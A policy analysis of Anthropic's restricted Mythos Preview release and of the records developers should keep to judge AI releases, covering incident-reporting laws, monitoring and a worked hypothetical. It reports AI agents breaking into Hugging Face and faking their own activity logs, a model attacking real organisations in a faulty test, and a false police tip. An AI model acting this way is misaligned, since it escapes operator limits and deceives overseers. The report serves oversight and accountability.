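The ledger leaves out most of the places where Mythos Preview was used. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than the total number of entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Companies can fix their own products quickly, but open-source projects often rely on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down.

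Repairs also lag behind discoveries. Software companies usually allow 90 days before they publish a flaw, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low count in May. By November this reason was weaker for the first 1,596 reports, but it still applied to many later ones.

But the ledger cannot show success either, because Anthropic does not count how many users have installed each repair, and no one knows how many flaws remain. Defenders have found most of the flaws if critical software contained 200,000 before the project began, but only about 1 percent if it contained ten million. In the second case, an attacker who needs only one flaw would have almost as many to choose from as before.

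Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by checking how many from one catch turn up in a second, and a similar method would work for software flaws. Suppose one search of a program finds 1,000 flaws, a second independent search finds 500, and 100 appear in both. The first search found a fifth of the flaws in the second, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 5,000. The real total would be higher if some flaws are easy to find and turn up in every search. Zhipu's list of 2,436 flaws and Anthropic's list of 37,966 candidates probably cover some of the same projects, and comparing them would give a first estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered.

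A bigger difficulty is deciding how much of the repair work depended on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted serious flaws from 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. If nothing else had changed, about 72 percent of the May flaws would be attributable to the model. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of computing, OpenAI had its own programme, and alarm about the model had made people look harder. Some of the same flaws might have turned up if Anthropic had spent the money on Opus 4.6.

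The Firefox figures suggest that the new model is better at finding flaws, since Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The comparison would be stronger evidence if Mozilla had put the same effort into both searches, but Anthropic's account does not establish that it did. By contrast, Mythos Preview found one additional flaw, of low severity, in curl in May, after several other AI tools had already searched it. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

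The alarm itself had an effect. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, Alspach (2026) interviewed security consultants who said company boards had started to listen. One at Accenture said about 80 percent of clients had at first wanted only to install patches faster, but about 80 percent now wanted to rethink their whole approach. The consultants, who sell help with this work, also said progress varied widely between companies.

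### Why few exploited flaws do not show safety

VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting two of the 442 catalogued flaws, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto. Garrity concludes that the danger has not matched Anthropic's description. But two is not unusually low. If attackers exploited 1 percent of all catalogued flaws, one would expect about four among 442, with an 18 percent chance of two or fewer.

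The 442 flaws are also the wrong sample for measuring what attackers gained, because defenders found them first and mostly reported them privately. If a criminal finds a flaw with an AI model and exploits it, nobody credits the flaw to Anthropic. If the project works perfectly, attackers exploit none of the flaws it finds, so a low count of exploited flaws could mean either that the project is successful or that it finds flaws nobody cares about.

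Knowing when the two attacks began would help. If attackers were using a flaw before Anthropic reported it, the discovery helped to stop them. If they learned of the flaw from the published fix, the discovery may have helped them attack.

The second possibility matters more now that models can turn repairs into exploits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users take 90 days to install a repair and that attackers used to need 60 days to work out an exploit from it. Users were then exposed for 30 days. If attackers now need two days, users are exposed for 88 days. A project that produces thousands of repairs would create a period of exposure like this with each one.

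Real delays are long enough to make this a serious concern. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and users then had to install the fix. The magazine that published Poireault's (2026) article on the dispute, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, had reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. Attackers are already using these flaws, so organisations have strong reason to patch them quickly.

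The total number of newly catalogued flaws cannot yet show an effect on attacks. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in 2026 by early November, but defenders with better tools would raise that number even if attackers did nothing new. Judging the effect would require monthly counts of the flaws that attackers exploited, from whatever source, before and after both April and August. A rise after August but not after April would point to open-weight models rather than Mythos Preview.

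### What attackers gained from a restricted release

Attackers had no legitimate access to Mythos Preview, so its release could help them only indirectly. Someone could steal the model or misuse a partner's access, and each new group of users makes that a little easier. Someone could also steal the full list of unrepaired flaws, which would give attackers a stock of weaknesses to exploit. Until a flaw's disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of it, which reveals no details but lets others check the record later.

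The announcement might also have made rivals hurry, though there is little sign of that so far. The gap AISI measured between open and closed models had already narrowed by June, when GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came two months later, so Zhipu had probably planned much of the work before April. In July, Mythos 5, a later model, attacked real organisations during a faulty test. That would count against Project Glasswing only if the project had hastened the model's development.

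Access on looser terms carries more direct risk. The Hacker News reports tests of Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks at different levels of access under the October programme. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. At the level meant for purely defensive work, they blocked 46. At the next level, meant for teams that carry out authorised attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Protection at that level depends on how Anthropic vets applicants.

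### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it has just begun.

The part of the forecast about safeguards came true early, if GLM-5.3 counts. Zhipu released the model within three months of the forecast, and simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. According to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received.

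It is less clear whether "many" companies have such models. OpenAI was close in April, and Zhipu has a model that Anthropic considers comparable, but it scores lower on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic never said what score would make a model Mythos-class, and its staff announced that the comparable models had arrived. A fairer test would be whether several companies' models match the April version of Mythos Preview on exploit-building tests that were still hard for it, such as ExploitBench.

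How far open models lag behind closed ones may also depend on the test. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* noted that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 did worse than several much older closed models on a set of abstract puzzles, which put it about ten months behind. Open models may be closer to closed ones on the tests their developers track than on the varied work of a real attack.

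The forecast looks roughly right about timing so far, but its numbers are still unproven. It was about models rather than attacks, so a year without a major cyberattack would not refute it.

### A provisional verdict for each world

| Comparison world | Effect of the restricted release on risk | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Open release in April 2026 | Lower | Fairly high |
| No model this capable | Probably higher at first, unknown over five years | Low |
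| A rival's release, with no head start | Probably slightly lower | Moderate |

These judgments rest on the evidence above, and the changes in catastrophic risk were probably all small. Nobody has shown a likely route from a software exploit to a million deaths.

An open release would have given attackers a tool for building exploits when maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws it could find. Many more defenders would have had the tool too, but they would have gained less than attackers. Too few people were available to check and repair flaws, and attackers do not need a maintainer's approval to act. The difference from what happened is mainly the four to five months before GLM-5.3, plus whatever defenders repaired in that time. Evidence that criminals already had equally good tools in April, or that somebody had stolen Mythos Preview, would weaken this verdict.

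The capability itself probably raised the risk at first. Without such a model, defenders would still have had Opus 4.6 and could have found many of the same flaws, though with more false alarms. They would not have faced attackers who can build exploits cheaply, as attackers increasingly can. This verdict would change if most serious flaws in critical systems were gone within a year or two, which the overlap between the flaws found in independent searches could show. It would also change if Mozilla or another partner repeated a search with an older model and the same budget and found only a small fraction of what Mythos Preview had.

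The rival's world is the closest comparison for the choice Anthropic faced. GLM-5.3 would probably have arrived in August anyway, and a full equivalent of Mythos Preview perhaps around the end of the year. Defenders would have met both with more unrepaired software and less warning. The advantage of the actual world is the repairs made and installed because of Project Glasswing, minus the exploits that attackers built from those repairs. The case for the restricted release would be much stronger if partners' records showed that, before August, they had repaired most of the serious flaws they found and users had installed the repairs. If the repairs were still pending when GLM-5.3 came out, the head start achieved little, and a wave of attacks built from published repairs could mean that it did harm.

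## What to record so that later judgments are possible

A developer has to start keeping records before a release, because much of the evidence needed to judge its effects later is easy to collect at the time and very hard to recover afterwards. For example, we could judge Project Glasswing more confidently if anyone knew how many users had installed each repair before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic does not count this, and it may be impossible to reconstruct by 2030.

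### What to write down, and when

| When | What to record | What nobody could establish later without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A dated forecast of harms and benefits, with probabilities | What the developer expected before it knew the outcome |
| Before release | The comparison world | Which other options the developer had |
| Before release | Baseline measurements, such as attacks per year and the time users take to install repairs | Whether anything changed after the release |
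| At release | Who got access, when, and with which safeguards | Whether an effect began with access or before it |
| Afterwards | Misuse and near misses, and how hard people looked for them | How often danger arose, and what stopped it |
| Afterwards | Defenders' actions, including installed repairs | How much protection the release provided |
| Afterwards | Rivals' release dates and earlier plans | The lead time |
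| Afterwards | Counts of use | Whether more incidents mean more danger or only more use |
| Throughout | Archived versions of the model | How the model performs on tests invented later |
| Throughout | An independent keeper | Whether anybody altered the record |
| Throughout | A fixed date for review | Whether somebody picked the moment to suit the verdict |

Forecasts are most useful if they include events that will probably happen, because nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe that never comes. A developer that expects defenders to benefit can record how many flaws it thinks they will fix within six months and when it thinks a rival will match the model. If both guesses are badly wrong, a reviewer has good reason to distrust the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, which depended on them.

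The developer should describe the comparison world as a choice it could have made, and say why it rejected that choice. Recording baselines is even more urgent, because once most programmers have used a model for a year, researchers will struggle to find a control group that hasn't, and nobody can go back to measure how quickly hospitals used to install software patches.

A developer should record the date of every change in access to a model, not just the launch date. Anthropic changed the terms of access to its strongest models several times between April and October 2026, and a reviewer would need those dates to see whether attacks or repairs became more or less frequent as access changed. If the developer gives groups access in stages, it should also record how it chose the order.

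The record of each incident needs at least three dates: when it happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told the people affected. Anthropic's model sent a false tip in July, but Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not tell the Philadelphia police about it until early October. A reviewer with only the October date might blame a model that did not yet exist in July.

Archived models let people ask questions that nobody had thought of at release. Scientists at Cape Grim in Tasmania have stored tanks of clean air since 1978, and later researchers found ozone-depleting gases in them that no instrument could detect when the tanks were filled. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Retesting a model also requires its filters, instructions and tools, because its behaviour depends on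 them. For a model that finds software flaws, the archive should also hold the software as it stood on release day.

### A sample record

Suppose a company is about to release Ferret, an imaginary model that finds software flaws. The record defines a serious attack as one that shuts down an essential service for at least 100,000 people for a day. All the figures are invented.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
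| 1 February 2027 | Comparison world: the company shelves Ferret, and rivals keep to their own plans |
| 1 February 2027 | Baseline: 30 serious attacks in 2026 exploited flaws in 50 widely used programs |
| 1 February 2027 | Forecast: a rival will publish an equivalent open-weight model in 9 months (80 percent range: 4 to 18) |
| 1 February 2027 | Forecast: by then, users will have installed repairs for 80 percent of the serious flaws Ferret finds |
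| 1 February 2027 | Forecast: in the following year these repairs will prevent 20 serious attacks, and attackers will learn enough from the repairs to carry out 2 |
| 1 February 2027 | Estimate: one serious attack in 100,000 would kill a million people |
| 1 March 2027 | Release to 60 vetted organisations, which start searching the 50 programs |
| 1 November 2027 | A rival publishes an equivalent open-weight model. Ferret has found 4,000 serious flaws, and users have installed repairs for 2,400 |
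| November 2027 to October 2028 | 43 serious attacks on the 50 programs: 38 through flaws nobody had repaired, and 5 through exploits that attackers built from repairs before users installed them |
| November 2027 to October 2028 | When attackers tried a flaw that users had already repaired, they got in another way one time in three |
| March 2027 to February 2029 | Ferret acted outside its instructions 10 times in a million sessions in the first year, and 25 times in five million in the second |
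| 1 March 2030 | Review. The archive holds Ferret, its predecessor, and the 50 programs as they were on release day |

The rival's model may account for much of the rise in serious attacks from 30 to 43. That model also arrives in the comparison world, so the rise alone doesn't show that Ferret did harm.

1. Estimate how many flaws there were. The reviewer runs the rival's model on the archived programs. It finds 5,000 serious flaws, 2,000 of them also on Ferret's list, which suggests a total of about 10,000. Since users had repaired 2,400, some 7,600 remained when the rival's model came out.
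2. Find out what depended on Ferret. Given the same budget, the archived predecessor finds 1,000 of Ferret's 4,000 flaws. If the same share applies to the repaired ones, 1,800 of the 2,400 repairs depended on Ferret.
3. Estimate the attacks prevented. Attackers used 38 of the 7,600 unrepaired flaws, or 0.5 percent. At that rate the 1,800 repaired flaws would have led to nine attacks. Attackers would have found another way in for three of those, which leaves six.
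4. Subtract the attacks that the project caused. All five exploits built from repairs used flaws that the predecessor misses, so the reviewer counts all five against Ferret.
5. Convert the result. The release prevented one serious attack on balance, which at 1 in 100,000 lowers the probability of a million deaths by 0.001 percentage points.

The reviewer should not put much weight on that one attack. A count of five is compatible with a true average from about two to twelve, so the net effect could be anything from four fewer attacks to six more. The total number of flaws is also uncertain, because two searches tend to find the same easy ones. If the programs contained 20,000 flaws, the repairs prevented only two or three attacks and the project did slightly more harm than good. The range of possible net effects includes zero, so the record does not show whether the release raised or lowered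 the risk.

The record is still useful to the company. Its forecast of the rival's date was good, but it expected to prevent 20 attacks and cause two, and the best estimates are that it prevented six and caused five. Users installed repairs more slowly than the company had hoped, and attackers learned more from the repairs. Next time it could get repairs onto more machines before publishing the details.

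Gaps in the record would have changed the answer. If Ferret's predecessor had not been archived, the reviewer would have credited Ferret with all 2,400 repairs and estimated three fewer attacks instead of one fewer. If nobody had recorded how the five exploits were made, the estimate would have been six fewer. Incidents in which Ferret exceeded its instructions rose from 10 to 25, but the reviewer could tell from the session counts that the rate fell from ten per million sessions to five, provided the company searched equally hard in both years.

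### What the law requires in December 2026

No law requires a record like Ferret's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest in its aims. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law is meant to generate evidence by having companies disclose what they know and public bodies check it. This evidence is intended to help policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

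California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, these large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, along with its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

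These documents would give a later reviewer a dated starting point, but the law does not require probabilities, a comparison world or any measure of benefits. It also has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). This is in effect a pre-AI baseline, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too.

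Incident reports could supply the later entries. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term the three laws define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports.

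| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
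| EU code of practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines are short, but few events trigger them. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or some other actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

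That is why the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face produced no mandatory report in California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had thought the question arguable, and the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish. They object that officials would often need a detailed report to work out whether an event showed deception or greater risk, but the law requires one only if it did.

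The legislature had chosen a narrow definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in.

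From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists very few, the narrow definition of an incident will be enough to explain the low count. An outside reviewer also could not connect an incident to a particular release, because the figures will be anonymous and combined and the underlying reports are exempt from public-records requests.

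OpenAI notified the EU about the break-in, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another. METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI set the limits. It covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A reviewer building an event tree would therefore lack the information for its most important branches.

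GovAI, a research group, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
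6. Try out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first and fifth recommendations would help most in judging risk after the fact, because near misses are common enough to count and reviewers can reanalyse retained data. The fourth would help when a criminal uses a model and the victim never learns which one. None of the seven covers benefits, so a developer whose model helped repair a thousand dangerous flaws would report only what went wrong, and anyone relying on these reports would tend to conclude that releases raise risk.

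### Federal guidance and public databases

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, voluntary advice that goes further than the state laws. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so breaks the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

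The break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition of a control incident well. A control near miss is one step further from catastrophe, so it is easier to count, but a reviewer must estimate more of the steps that would have had to follow for a catastrophe to happen.

The guidance has ten practices, from preparing technical controls to sharing information publicly. Hoefer reports that it calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. Both are needed because the OpenAI agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train and test agents. It does not count an action as a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into it, so the resulting records would contain little information about misuse. The agencies still list a common severity scale as future work. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*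 (2026) also listed evidence collection and information sharing among the subjects that need more work.

Public databases cover a wider range of harms in less depth. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms, and its entry numbers had reached almost 1,700 by September 2026. It relies on people to submit reports, which are mostly news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. The monitor also tracks "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

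MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the entries in the AI Incident Database. Its *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But reports to the database are voluntary, and MIT advises users to treat trends as indicative only.

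The databases can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had expected, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often harm occurs per use, because they contain no counts of use and journalists' interest in AI changes from year to year. Counting entries by the date they were added can also make old problems look recent. One entry from September 2026 concerns a police lieutenant in Kansas who used a licence-plate system to follow his wife, but local television had reported his arrest in 2022.

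Open-weight models create a gap in all of these systems. As *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out, a developer usually cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy AI. For GLM-5.3, the firms that investigate break-ins may have the best records of misuse, and whoever keeps the log would have to collect reports from them.

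### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Some of the most useful evidence is also the most valuable to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR let Anthropic redact non-public information before publication, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

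The arrangement still gave the public more than Anthropic's own account would have. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there had been redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had also read a private version of the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2025) found the redactions in another Anthropic report justified on balance. The public can therefore rely on an outside reader with full access to check whether secrecy is reasonable, as long as it trusts that reader.

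A training method that would help a rival in 2026 will probably be worth little in 2032, so the developer could deposit the full record with an independent keeper for later publication. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the record immediately, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws, so that others could detect any later change. Details that would help someone make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, so only vetted reviewers should ever see them.

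Current rules don't make developers keep records long enough for later judgments. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU code sets the same minimum for incident records. A developer that publishes a redacted assessment in December 2026 could destroy the original in December 2031, just when someone judging the first five years would need it. Keeping records for ten years would leave time for a review and for a dispute about the result.

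### Candour and lawsuits

An honest incident report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer observes that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Concern about legal exposure is realistic, since California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

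Aviation has dealt with the same problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how early they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

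The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names and other identifying details. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received well over a million reports.

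Denmark provides something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory but confidential and protected those who filed reports from punishment, and in the first year controllers filed more than 900. The duty to report accounts for some of that rise, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the protection. But Danish airspace is very unlikely to have become sixty times as dangerous, so the rise does show that a count of reports can greatly understate the number of incidents.

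*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests similar safe harbours for AI developers, which would shield them from liability arising from what they report. It also suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. With a broad safe harbour, people harmed by a model might lose the evidence they need to sue. The aviation rule is a reasonable compromise, since it encourages pilots to report near misses without excusing accidents.

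Anonymity would work less well for AI companies than for pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies could have had a thousand agents attack a website, and anyone who followed the news would guess which one it was. Confidential reporting may suit individual engineers better. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, according to the Assembly's analysis.

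Confidential reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. NASA gives this warning about its own reports. Such reports are better for finding branches missing from an event tree. To estimate a rate, the record keeper needs a source that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as a fixed random sample of sessions.

### Privacy, cost and gaming

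A sample of sessions contains people's private conversations. Most of the plan needs only totals, such as the number of sessions and the share that safeguards blocked, and a developer can publish those without revealing anything about individual users. But if the developer deletes everything else, nobody can search the records later. After its agents attacked real organisations, AISI could search 40,000 old records for similar behaviour because it had kept them. Those records came from its own tests, and users have a much stronger claim to have their conversations deleted. A developer could keep a small, sealed random sample with names removed and destroy it after the review. Few people should have access to the sample, because users can sometimes be identified even without their names.

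Some of these items cost less to record than others. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping it working is harder, because someone has to maintain the software and find suitable chips. Baselines can be expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so developers might reserve trials of that size for capabilities that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena propose reducing the burden of incident reports by asking for a brief notice at first and a full account after the emergency. They also favour regular reports over a rush of assessments before each launch.

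The last objection is that companies will improve their numbers instead of their safety. A developer judged by its count of near misses can lower the count by looking for them less, and a developer judged by how many flaws it finds can report thousands of trivial ones. A company can also write forecasts so vague that no outcome would contradict them. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem in the law, where a company that must report only what its risk assessments reveal has a reason to carry out fewer of them.

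An independent record keeper can make this harder by rejecting forecasts without numbers, choosing the sample of sessions itself, and recording how many people searched for incidents and for how long. It could also plant a few staged incidents in the logs. If the developer's monitors catch 12 of 20, a reviewer can estimate that they missed about two in five real incidents of the same kind. A developer that stopped looking would catch fewer staged incidents.

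Whoever keeps the records needs secure funding and no stake in the verdict, and no organisation now has that job for AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among leading companies to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but how they use it is unclear. A government institute such as AISI has the expertise, but it also tests models before release and might later have to judge its own advice. The US aviation regulator had the same conflict of interest in 1975, so it handed its safety reports to NASA.
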